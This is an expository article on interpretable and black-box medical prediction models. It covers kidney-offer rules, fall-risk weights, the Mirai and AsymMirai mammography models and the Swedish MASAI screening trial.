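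Noise in the outcomes helps simpler models match the accuracy of complex ones. If two patients have identical records and only one dies, no model can predict both outcomes correctly, however complex it is. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) links this kind of uncertainty to large Rashomon sets and the existence of simpler accurate models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) examined decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets and found that a larger fraction of the simpler models were good.

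None of this guarantees a good simple model for a particular problem. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* reports that most real tabular datasets seem to have many good models, but that it is easy to construct cases with extremely few. A small Rashomon set may contain no simple models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that a simpler model exists if certain assumptions hold, but a developer may not know whether they do. "Simple" in these proofs can also mean, for example, a polynomial of lower degree, which a doctor may find no easier to follow. Even if a suitable model exists, it may be very hard to find. Developers therefore have to build both simple and complex models and compare them.

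### Which kidneys to offer out of turn

An October 2026 study of US kidney transplants made this comparison. In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors were never transplanted. The organisations that place kidneys offer each one to patients in a fixed order, and the kidney deteriorates while transplant centres turn it down. Staff can speed up the search by offering a kidney out of sequence, but this passes over patients with higher priority.

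Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built models to identify the kidneys that justify doing so. The models predict whether a patient among the first 100 in the sequence will accept the kidney. Of the kidneys still unplaced after those 100 patients, 58% were discarded, compared with 20% of all kidneys. The researchers had data on 143,821 kidneys and kept 21,574 for the final test.

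They gave each kind of mistake a cost. Leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence costs 1, because the kidney may go to waste. Moving an easy-to-place kidney out of sequence costs 0.5, because it is unfair to the patients it passes over. If *p* is the probability of early acceptance, the expected costs are

$$\text{keep in sequence: } 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{move out of sequence: } 0.5\,p$$

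These are equal when *p* is 2/3, so it is better to move any kidney with a probability below that. The value of 0.5 reflects a moral judgement about fairness and waste. Someone who considered the two mistakes equally bad would move only kidneys with a probability below 1/2.

The system combines a single decision tree with 80 rules that a program selected from a random forest. It works like this:

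1. Find the rules that a kidney satisfies. Each kidney ends up at exactly one leaf of the tree, and may match several of the 80 forest rules or none.
2. For each rule, look at separate validation data to see how often matching kidneys were accepted early, and calculate a 99% confidence interval for that share.
3. If the whole interval lies above 2/3, the rule certifies keeping the kidney in sequence. If the whole interval lies below 2/3, it certifies moving the kidney. Otherwise it certifies nothing.
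4. The forest rules certify a decision only if all the matching ones agree.
5. Follow a decision that both the tree and the forest rules certify, or that one certifies while the other certifies nothing.
6. Defer all other kidneys to a human expert.

For example, one rule covers kidneys with a very poor quality score, scarring in more than 20% of their filtering units, and damaged blood vessels. The tree's interval for these is 3% to 7%, so the system moves them. Another group has good quality scores but some scarring between the filtering units. Its interval is 49% to 71%, which includes 2/3, and no forest rule covers it, so the system defers these kidneys.

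The researchers compared the system with XGBoost, a black-box model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They also used XGBoost in place of the human expert on the deferred kidneys.

| Kidneys | Share of test set | Average cost, XGBoost | Average cost, interpretable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest rules agree | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| Only the tree certifies | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 |
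| Only the forest rules certify | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 |
| Deferred | 6.5% | 0.202 | 0.202 (XGBoost decides) |
| All | 100% | 0.131 | 0.143 |

The interpretable rules decided 93.5% of the cases, and the average cost was 9.1% higher than with XGBoost alone. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14% of kidneys that only one of the two models certified. If the system deferred these kidneys too, the rules would decide 79.4% of cases at a cost 3.1% above XGBoost's. The extra cost of using interpretable rules therefore depends on how many difficult cases people want them to decide.

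These figures slightly overstate the interpretable system's performance, because XGBoost decided its hardest cases. The decision tree alone had an average cost of 0.151, about 15% more than XGBoost but less than the 0.180 for the usual quality score alone, converted into a probability. The combined system achieved about three-quarters of XGBoost's improvement over that clinical baseline.

The test set included 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that had been discarded. XGBoost would have flagged 2,079 of them for faster placement, 159 more than the interpretable system's 1,920. Pollack and colleagues suggest that each flagged kidney could have gone to a patient, but that is a best case. The models predict how hard a kidney is to place in the normal sequence, and nobody knows how many of the flagged kidneys a centre would have accepted out of sequence.

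### What people could read in the kidney rules

A reader can see at once that one of the tree's rules will never apply to a new donor, because it covers only kidneys recovered up to 2019. The rule points to a wider problem with the data. The share of kidneys accepted early fell from 72% in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025, but the researchers mixed both periods in the training and test data, so the test doesn't show how well either model would predict next year's offers. Another learned rule uses a donor height below 65 cm, which the researchers suspect stands in for being a baby.

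The researchers also had an AI agent check the 113 rules that certified decisions against medical publications. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with a sudden kidney injury. Centres often refuse kidneys from these donors, although recent studies suggest that the kidneys can work well after transplant.

This information is useful, but it may not justify reversing the rules. The rules classify such kidneys as hard to place, which can be true even if they are worth placing, as the studies report. A good kidney that centres keep refusing might go to waste in the normal sequence. The finding is a better reason to persuade centres to accept these kidneys. The agent also chose the publications and criteria itself, so doctors would need to check its recommendations.

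### New weights for the nurses' form

Another way to limit the accuracy lost to interpretability is to improve a tool people already use. Nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals assess each patient's risk of falling once per shift. Their form has 18 yes-or-no items, each worth 1 to 7 points, and totals of 6 and 13 mark the boundaries between low, moderate and high risk. Experts chose the points from published evidence without fitting them to data.

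Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, used records of 54,207 hospital stays to find better weights. They kept the same items and the same two boundaries, and still added up the item scores. They required that no item lower the total score, and that a more serious answer, such as an older age group, never score less than a milder one.

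The AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.90 with the 18 items alone, and to 0.91 with 22 more items from the patients' electronic records. XGBoost, a black box, reached 0.93 and 0.94 on the same two sets, 0.03 higher in both cases. The extra items raised each model's AUC by only 0.01. The new weights include fractions, such as 6.5 points for needing help to move, but a computerised form can add those up.

However, these AUCs mainly measure how well the models predict what nurses did, not which patients fell. Only 498 of the stays included a fall, and nurses take precautions for patients who seem likely to fall, so recorded falls don't reliably reflect the underlying risk. The researchers labelled a stay high-risk if the patient consistently received many intensive precautions, and low-risk if the patient received hardly any. They left out most of the patients in between, which makes the groups easier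 to tell apart. The nurses had also already seen the scores on the existing form.

The counts of actual falls are less encouraging. With the boundary at 13 points, the existing form rated 183 of the 498 patients who fell as high-risk, and the new weights with the extra items rated 249, or 36% more. But the number of patients rated high-risk who didn't fall rose by 82%, from 7,115 to 12,922. The precautions may have prevented some of these patients from falling, so this comparison isn't a fair test either, but it is still a good reason to run a trial before changing the form.

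Another problem with the new weights is that a fall in the six months before admission, worth 5 points on the old form, is now worth nothing. Weights could not go below zero, so the data may even have favoured a negative one. Perhaps other items already capture the risk, or nurses give these patients fewer precautions than they should. A nurse can see the zero and ask about it, as doctors asked about asthma in the pneumonia model.

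Ganjkhanloo and colleagues also argue that their score is more stable than XGBoost. When they changed the definition of high risk, no item's share of the score's total weight varied by more than 3 percentage points, while one feature's share of XGBoost's SHAP attributions varied by 24 points. But weights and SHAP attributions are different quantities, and a model's attributions can shift a lot while its predictions barely change.

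### What a gap of 0.03 means for patients

An AUC of 0.91 instead of 0.94 means that the model wrongly ranks three more of every 100 random pairs of one high-risk and one low-risk patient. Working out how many patients this affects requires some assumptions. Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 400 are high-risk, which is close to the proportion in the falls study. Suppose also that the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width. Then

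$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An AUC of 0.91 corresponds to a distance of 1.90 and an AUC of 0.94 to a distance of 2.20. The hospital can then set its boundary in either of two ways:

| Model | AUC | False alarms if the hospital finds 360 of the 400 | High-risk patients found if it accepts 60 false alarms |
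|---|---|---|---|
| Existing form | 0.86 | 242 | 239 |
| New weights and extra items | 0.91 | 162 | 292 |
| XGBoost | 0.94 | 108 | 328 |

Under these assumptions, choosing the interpretable score over XGBoost means 54 more false alarms or 36 more missed patients per 1,000, which is substantial for a difference that looks small. The calculation is approximate because the real scores don't follow bell curves exactly. At a boundary that found 95% of high-risk patients, the study reported false positive rates of 46% for the existing form and 33% for the new weights, whereas the calculation gives 55% and 40%.

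Such a gap in accuracy matters more when errors can lead to unnecessary operations, which can injure patients, than when they set off unnecessary bed alarms, which are a nuisance. It also matters little if most cases are clear-cut, as with the 79% of kidneys on which the tree and the forest rules agreed. Part of a black-box model's advantage may be worthless in practice if it comes from a shortcut, such as using the hospital markers in chest X-rays.

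### Where the lost accuracy comes from

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports an average AUC of 0.883 for a linear model, 0.900 for the additive model and 0.917 for the black boxes. Replacing straight lines with curves closed half the gap between the linear model and the black boxes. The paper attributes the rest to interactions between features, so adding a few pairwise interactions, as in the pneumonia model, might recover some of it. A predictor rebuilt from the SHAP curves reached 0.895. On this measure, explaining a black box one feature at a time lost at least as much information as fitting an additive model from the start.

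Developers can use a black box to find out which curves and interactions an interpretable model needs. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) did this to improve a Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event, using data on falls among 220,341 Scottish adults aged 50 or over. They trained a random forest, then used SHAP to see which features they could drop, which had curved effects and which interacted. This is a mild form of distillation, where a trained model helps to build a simpler one. The black box is used only to design the final model, so nobody has to trust it when the final model makes a prediction.

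The advice helped most when there were too many features for a person to sort through. With 59 candidates, the Cox model's C-index, a version of AUC for the time until an event, rose only from 0.715 to 0.719. With 409 candidates, it rose from 0.713 to 0.722, while the number of fitted values fell from 423 to 129. The calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower when predictions are too extreme, also improved, from 0.846 to 0.952. But the best model with 409 candidates had a C-index only 0.003 higher than the best one with 59.

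Rudin expects small gaps in accuracy on tables whose columns are meaningful in themselves, such as age or creatinine. On such data, adjusting one algorithm's settings can matter more than switching to another algorithm. Deep learning has a much larger advantage on images and sound, where a single raw number means little, so mammograms are a harder test for interpretable models than hospital forms. Rudin also thinks that publications exaggerate the gaps, because journals prefer large improvements and researchers put more effort into their own method than into its competitors.

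That effort can be considerable. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a point score by hand before using the RiskSLIM program. Any difference in accuracy between a carefully tuned black box and a hastily built regression partly reflects how much effort went into each. The black box can also be the one that gets less effort. The developers of the falls score designed their method around the nurses' form but chose XGBoost's settings through what they call preliminary exploration, so the true gap there may be larger than 0.03.

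### Newer black boxes for tables

Most of Rudin's evidence predates networks pretrained to make predictions from tables, of which TabPFN is the best known. As Ebrahim (2026) explains in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, a developer trains such a network once on millions of simulated tables. A hospital then gives it a table of past patients, and the network predicts the risk for new patients without further fitting. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that researchers still understand very little about how these networks compute their predictions.

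*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) compares TabPFN with logistic regression on nine clinical classification tasks. On eight, the AUCs were within 0.016 of each other, and logistic regression was slightly ahead on two of those eight. On the ninth, a public dataset called Kidney that is unrelated to the transplant records, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.818 and logistic regression 0.688. An additive model or a decision tree might have closed much of that gap, but a developer who had tried only logistic regression would not have known that higher accuracy was possible.

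Newer versions of TabPFN don't always beat older black boxes either. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on a diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828) but lower on two large intensive care datasets (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792). It has a stronger record in finance, where *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that it had a higher AUC than CatBoost, another leading program based on decision trees, on 13 of 14 loan default datasets.

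Ebrahim tested calibration by simulating patients whose true risks were known. TabPFN-3.5 and a version of logistic regression designed for rare events had equivalent calibration errors in 44 of the 48 main scenarios, though the margins for equivalence were wide. TabPFN-3.5 was better in the other four, which all had only 200 patients and a 3% event rate. In 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, the study's three pretrained networks had clearly lower errors than the regression in 25% to 38% of cases and clearly higher errors in none. Pretrained networks therefore seem to have a limited advantage in calibration, mostly where data are scarce.

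Rudin has proposed two rules for settling such questions case by case. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. It would not have ruled out XGBoost for kidney offers or hospital falls, because XGBoost did better on the measures the researchers chose. The weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both studies did this, so a hospital can see how much accuracy it would lose with an interpretable model and decide whether being able to read the model's rules is worth the loss.

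## Mammography, with a simplified model and a trial of an opaque one

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and many countries use mammograms to screen women who have no symptoms. Software can help detect cancers that are already present and predict which women will develop cancer in the next few years, so that doctors can offer those women extra scans. For risk prediction, Rudin and others simplified a leading black box until people could follow part of its calculation. For detection, Swedish researchers tested a black box, without simplifying it, in a trial with more than 100,000 women.

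### How Mirai estimates risk

Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2021), in *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk*, introduced Mirai, a neural network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over periods of one to five years. They trained it on 210,819 examinations of 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. A standard examination has four X-rays, or views: one of each breast from above and one of each at an angle from the side. Mirai processes them in four stages:

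1. An image network converts each view into a list of numbers.
2. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, combines the four lists into one description of the whole examination.
3. Another part estimates traditional risk factors, such as age and family history, from that description. A hospital that knows the real values can enter them instead.
4. The last layer builds up the risk year by year, so the five-year risk can never be lower than the two-year risk.

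The team also guarded against the kind of shortcut that spoiled the chest X-ray models. Different mammography machines produce slightly different images. When the researchers trained a version of Mirai without a safeguard, a second program could partly identify the machine from the risk scores, with an AUC of 0.76. They then trained Mirai to keep this information out of its scores, and the second program's AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance.

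Mirai's five-year AUC was between 0.76 and 0.79 on new patients in Massachusetts, Sweden and Taiwan. The Tyrer-Cuzick model, a clinical standard based on information such as family history and hormonal factors, reached 0.62 on the Massachusetts patients. Radiologists' assessments of the same mammograms had an AUC of 0.92 for cancers diagnosed within one year but 0.62 over five years. Mirai's figures were 0.84 and 0.76, so it was worse than radiologists at finding present cancers but much better at predicting later ones.

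### The mirroring test

The first clue to what Mirai relied on came from a workaround for missing data. For *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) wanted to run Mirai on public datasets that showed only one breast per patient. Mirai requires images of both, so they used a mirror image for the missing side. Mirai's predicted risk was low for all of these patients. The researchers then took complete examinations and replaced one breast with a mirror image of the other. The predicted risk was again consistently low, even when the image contained a lesion that called for follow-up.

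If Mirai assessed each breast separately, a lesion that appeared on both sides should have raised the risk. The result suggests that Mirai depends heavily on differences between the breasts, which makes medical sense because radiologists also compare the two sides. However, no woman has perfectly symmetrical breasts, so mirrored examinations are unlike anything in Mirai's training data, and neural networks can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar images. A more convincing test is to build a model that uses only left-right differences and see how well it predicts cancer.

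### How AsymMirai works

AsymMirai is that model. It keeps Mirai's image network and replaces everything after it with a simple comparison, which makes it a form of distillation. It works like this:

1. Run each of the four views through the image network. This produces a coarse grid over each view, with 512 numbers describing the tissue at each position.
2. Flip the grid for one breast so that it lines up with the grid for the other.
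3. At each position, calculate how far apart the left and right numbers are.
4. Find the window, covering 1/25 of the view, where the difference is greatest. This gives one score for the views from above and one for the angled views.
5. Average the two scores. A higher average means a higher risk of cancer.

*VMRA-MaR* (2025), a later model that builds on AsymMirai, uses this formula for the difference at a position (*h*, *w*):

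$$D(h,w)=\sqrt{\sum_{c}\big(L_c(h,w)-R_c(h,w)\big)^2}$$

Here *L* and *R* are the left grid and the flipped right grid, and *c* runs over the numbers at that position. Suppose the position had two numbers instead of 512, with 6 and 5 on the left and 3 and 1 on the right. The differences are 3 and 4, so *D* is √(9 + 16) = 5. If 5 is the highest value for the views from above and 3 is the highest for the angled views, the examination's score is 4.

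The original Mirai keeps only the highest value of each of the 512 features across a view and discards its location. AsymMirai keeps the locations, so the window can be shown as a red box on the mammogram. Unlike a saliency map, the box is part of the calculation, because AsymMirai's score is the difference measured inside it.

The image network remains a black box. A radiologist can see where the two sets of numbers differ most, but not what each number represents. The difference might reflect a lump, denser tissue or a fold of skin, and the radiologist has to look at the mammogram and guess which. People could likewise follow only the last steps of the seizure network with prototypes.

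### What the simpler model loses

Donnelly and colleagues compared the two models on 41,988 screening examinations of 16,314 patients from Emory University's hospitals in the United States. Fewer patients had enough follow-up for the longer periods, and 5,419 had enough for the five-year period.

| Period | AUC, AsymMirai | AUC, Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 years | 0.69 | 0.74 |
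| 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 years | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The one-year figures are higher partly because some of those cancers were already present when the women had their mammograms. Neither model is meant for diagnosis, so the figures for later years are a better guide to their performance.

Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference in performance between the two models (p < 0.001 at five years). Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar and point out that the confidence intervals overlap, but both models scored the same patients, so the relevant test is on the difference between them. Suppose a health service offers extra scans to the women with the highest scores, and accepts that 10% of the women who won't develop cancer will be among them. Under the bell-curve assumption used for hospital falls, it would reach about 31 of every 100 women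 who develop cancer within five years with an AUC of 0.71, and about 24 with an AUC of 0.66. The gap was smaller for women under 50, for whom the five-year AUCs were 0.65 and 0.66.

The correlation between AsymMirai's and Mirai's scores was about 0.70, so a straight-line formula based on AsymMirai's score would account for about half of the variation in Mirai's (0.70² = 0.49). Left-right differences are clearly important to Mirai's predictions, but when the two models disagree about a patient, AsymMirai can't be used to explain Mirai's score.

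Both models were less accurate for African American women. Over three years, AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.63 for African American patients and 0.73 for white patients, and Mirai had 0.69 and 0.77. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the gap to the image network that the models share. African American patients supplied 3.75% of its training data but 42% of the Emory data. According to The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model*, an earlier validation of Mirai at seven hospitals described its results for Black and white patients at Emory as similar. Those results were sensitivities of 33.9% for Black patients and 40.0% for white patients, so Mirai flagged a smaller share of the future cancers in Black patients.

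Researchers found this weakness by computing the AUC separately for each group, not by reading AsymMirai's calculation. They can compute group AUCs equally well for a black box.

### Errors that a radiologist can see

The red box is more useful for judging individual predictions. Donnelly and colleagues describe three women who received moderate or high scores from AsymMirai and did not develop cancer. One had implants in both breasts, but one view left out the right implant, which made the two sides look different. Another was badly positioned for the X-ray. The third had harmless specks of calcium. In the first two cases, a radiologist could see from the box that an implant or a positioning error had caused the score, and disregard the score.

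Mirai correctly rated the woman with implants as low-risk, at the 20th percentile. It put the other two at the 84th and 95th percentiles, with no indication of what had gone wrong. So in these three cases AsymMirai made one more mistake than Mirai, but its mistakes were easier to recognise. The researchers picked the examples without knowing Mirai's scores, which makes the comparison fairer, but three patients are too few to show how often the box would help.

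Donnelly and colleagues also used the box to look for patients whose scores might be more reliable. For women with several screenings, they measured how far the box had moved since the previous screening. It had moved by no more than 40% of its own size in 183 women with enough follow-up to test three-year predictions. AsymMirai's AUC was 0.92 for this group, compared with 0.68 for all patients.

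This figure needs a lot of caution. Only five of the 549 women whose boxes stayed in place (0.9%) developed cancer, compared with 2.6% of all the Emory patients, so an AUC for 183 of them depends on five cancers at most. The researchers also chose the 40% limit after seeing that accuracy was highest below it, which tends to overstate how accurate a model will be for new patients. Showing that AsymMirai beats Mirai here would also require Mirai's AUC for the same 183 women. The finding is a reasonable hypothesis for a larger study, and it could not have come from a black box that produced only a score.

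### Other evidence about what Mirai uses

Later research has explained some of what AsymMirai leaves opaque. *Using Explainable AI to Characterize Features* (2025) matched Mirai's 512 features with things radiologists recognise in mammograms. The researchers then built a smaller model from 18 features that responded to calcifications, which are specks of calcium that can be harmless or an early sign of cancer. Among women with no cancer diagnosis in the first six months, both this model and the full Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for a model built from 18 features for masses. Radiologists confirmed that Mirai used benign calcifications.

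This explanation is an alternative to the one based on left-right differences, but both can be partly right, since calcifications in one breast make it differ from the other. The calcification explanation also complicates the third of Donnelly and colleagues' errors. If harmless calcifications carry some information about future cancer, a radiologist who dismissed the score because of them might be ignoring a valid warning.

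In *Developing Informatics Frameworks for Evaluating Deep Learning Algorithms for Mammography*, Ramwala (2025) masked one region of the output of Mirai's image network at a time and recorded how much the risk score changed. The score depended mostly on small areas, and the places where cancer later appeared influenced it significantly. But some influential areas were not lesions, and in one case the most important patch contained overlapping blood vessels.

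Another possible problem is that the image network responds to objects that doctors have left in or on the breast. In *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Mirai's image network to sort patches of mammograms into groups, then fitted a regression to find which groups went with later cancer. Some of the groups linked to higher risk consisted mainly of skin markers or biopsy clips, which are tiny pieces of metal that mark where a sample was taken. These may not strictly be shortcuts, because a woman who has needed a biopsy may really be at higher risk. The regression was also a new model, so it shows that the image network picks up clips but not how much Mirai's own predictions depend on them. AsymMirai uses the same image network and might pick out a clip in one breast as a difference between the two, but its box would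 then be on the clip.

### Later tests

Researchers at other institutions have tested Mirai repeatedly, with mixed results. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a comparison of several models in which Mirai's five-year AUC was 0.67, against 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick. Avendano, Marino and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, applied it to 3,110 Mexican women and got a C-index of 0.63. Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, tested Mirai and three other models on 112,621 British mammograms that radiologists had judged clear. The AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.72, but they did not say which model had which result.

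Mirai's accuracy dropped from its original figures partly because several of these tests left out cancers that were already visible, which are easier to predict. Even so, the choice of hospital and patients seems to affect Mirai's accuracy by at least 0.05, the gap between Mirai and AsymMirai.

Later projects have mostly used AsymMirai as a starting point for new models. *Mammo-FM* (2025) replaces AsymMirai's image network with one trained on mammograms paired with radiologists' reports. *VMRA-MaR* tracks the point of greatest difference over several screenings and raises the risk score if the point stays in roughly the same place. This rule is questionable because, in Donnelly and colleagues' data, women whose boxes stayed in place had a lower cancer rate than average. Neither project tested the original AsymMirai at a new hospital, which Donnelly and colleagues had suggested as a next step.

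### The MASAI trial

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden, where radiologists are in short supply. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could make many second readings unnecessary. It used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a commercial program for detecting cancers that are already present. Transpara is built on deep neural networks, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*.

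Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual two readings or to this procedure:

1. The software gives the examination a score from 1 to 10.
2. If the score is between 1 and 9, one radiologist reads the mammogram. If it is 10, two radiologists do.
3. The radiologists see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they also see marks on the areas that the software has identified as suspicious.
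4. The radiologists decide whether to call the woman back for more tests.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Many are aggressive, and some are cancers the radiologists missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the trial, as given in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

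| Result | With the software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were not called back) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, about what one would expect from the procedure. If a tenth of examinations score 10, then 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%.

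The trial tested whether the new procedure was non-inferior, meaning no worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the researchers had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the usual one. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.2, so the trial established non-inferiority, but the confidence interval also includes ratios above 1, so the trial did not show that the software reduces interval cancers.

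Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", reports 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without. The counts are correct, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, notes that the reduction was not significant. The same caution applies to invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and large ones (38 against 48), which Gommers and colleagues report only descriptively.

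The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but its meaning depends on which extra cancers the radiologists found. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published percentages imply about 338 cancers found with the software and 262 without:

$$\frac{338}{338+82}=80.5\%\qquad\qquad\frac{262}{262+93}=73.8\%$$

Screening with the software found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. The usual procedure would probably have found many of the others at a later screening, and finding them sooner may help. Some could be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks a benefit is more likely than overdiagnosis, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening rounds should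 help settle this, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the software group if the software led to earlier detection.

### No contest between the two systems

Nobody has compared AsymMirai with Transpara, the software in the Swedish trial, and the two are used for different tasks. Transpara's success therefore does not show that a black box is better than an interpretable model at reading mammograms.

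The closest comparison is between the original Mirai and a later version of Transpara. Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models*, tested both on 20,187 Swedish examinations. For detecting cancer, Transpara had an AUC of 0.92 and Mirai 0.88. For predicting interval cancers in women with clear screenings, both had an AUC of 0.76, while a separate risk model from Transpara's makers had 0.81.

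The Transpara risk model combines three quantities that a doctor can name: a score for suspicious lesions, breast density and a score for tissue texture. Mirai is a single black box that learned to predict risk directly from images. The Transpara model is still far from transparent, because neural networks produce its lesion score, and the models were trained on different data. But dividing the task into meaningful parts did not prevent the Transpara model from being the most accurate.

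### Can a trial take the place of inspection?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors have never insisted on understanding their tools. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and that they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations also have a poor record in medicine, where treatments that made sense in theory have turned out to be useless or harmful. When knowledge of causes is this unreliable, London thinks verifying a tool's accuracy for a particular task matters more than being able to explain it. Giving up accuracy for an explanation could then harm patients.

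Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a similar position in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They mainly criticize post-hoc explanation. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray mattered, but the doctor still has to guess why it mattered, and people tend to assume the model used whatever they would have used. They think such methods can help developers find faults but can't justify a decision about one patient. They recommend thorough validation in many settings instead of a rule that clinical models must be explainable. Their point about guessing also applies to AsymMirai's red box, even though the box shows exactly where the score came from.

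MASAI is a good example of what London has in mind. It measured something that matters to patients and that no one could have learned by reading a model. Someone who understood every step of AsymMirai would still not know how many cancers would appear between screenings if a country adopted it. To guard against unforeseen faults, the researchers also checked safety after the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the detection rate at that point was 6.1 per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without.

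But the comparison with drugs is imperfect, because companies keep changing their software and a drug like aspirin stays the same molecule. MASAI tested version 1.7.0, and newer versions existed by the time the final results appeared, almost five years after the first women enrolled. Wang and colleagues used version 2.1.0. Developers can run a new version on stored mammograms to check that it still detects cancers, which is much quicker than another trial. But this will not show how radiologists respond to the new version's scores, or whether fewer women develop interval cancers.

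A trial also covers only certain patients and equipment. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* notes that MASAI took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The type of machine can affect a model's performance. One of the four risk models that Rothwell and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.68 on images from GE machines and 0.62 on images from Philips ones, while the other three changed little. London could reply that this is a reason for more testing, and Rothwell and colleagues did find the problem by testing. Inspecting a model might reveal such a problem earlier, but only if the problem is in a part that people can read. The part of AsymMirai most likely to perform badly with a new machine is its image network, which nobody can read.

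The trial tested the software within a workflow where at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Gommers told The ASCO Post for *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the results do not support replacing radiologists. A hospital that let the software clear low-scoring women with no human reading would have no evidence to support doing so. The trial also does not show whether the benefit came from the scores, the marks or the extra attention that radiologists gave to high-scoring women.

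The hardest limitation to overcome is that a trial measures averages. MASAI showed that the procedure works about as well as the old one for Swedish women as a group, but it can't identify a woman with cancer whose score is too low because of how she stood at the machine. The radiologist who read her mammogram could still notice the cancer. This protection doesn't require an explanation of the software, because the radiologist can read the evidence in the image. However, the protection is weakened because a radiologist who sees a score of 2 may look less carefully.

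Risk prediction lacks this protection. Radiologists' own assessments had an AUC of 0.62 over five years, so a doctor who looks at the mammogram can't tell whether Mirai's estimate is right. A trial of five-year predictions would also take more than five years. The case for an inspectable model is therefore stronger for Mirai's task than for Transpara's, even though AsymMirai offers only a partial view and is less accurate.

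Hospitals can also limit the harm from a wrong prediction by using a model only to decide whose mammogram to read first. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes using Mirai this way at a US hospital that serves many uninsured patients. Mirai flagged 525 of 4,145 women, including 17 of the 25 whose cancers screening detected. On certain days, flagged women could have their mammograms read immediately and get any further tests the same day. Half of those who needed more tests had finished them within 1.3 hours of the mammogram, compared with 35 days for flagged women on other days. The eight women with cancer whom Mirai did not flag still had a radiologist read their mammograms in the normal way. But the scores may have influenced the radiologists, who called back 31% of the women in the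 fast group and 21.5% of the flagged women on other days. Chung and colleagues think radiologists may have been more willing to order tests because they knew the patient was at high risk and she was still in the building.

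## A neural network replaced by wavelets in cosmology and cell biology

Researchers in the Swedish trial could judge the software by counting cancers, because it was meant to help find them. But a cosmologist who trains a neural network on simulated universes already knows how much matter each one contains, and wants to learn which features of a map reveal it. Knowing this can help astronomers design better observations, as Ha and colleagues point out, and can show whether a network relies on quirks of the simulation.

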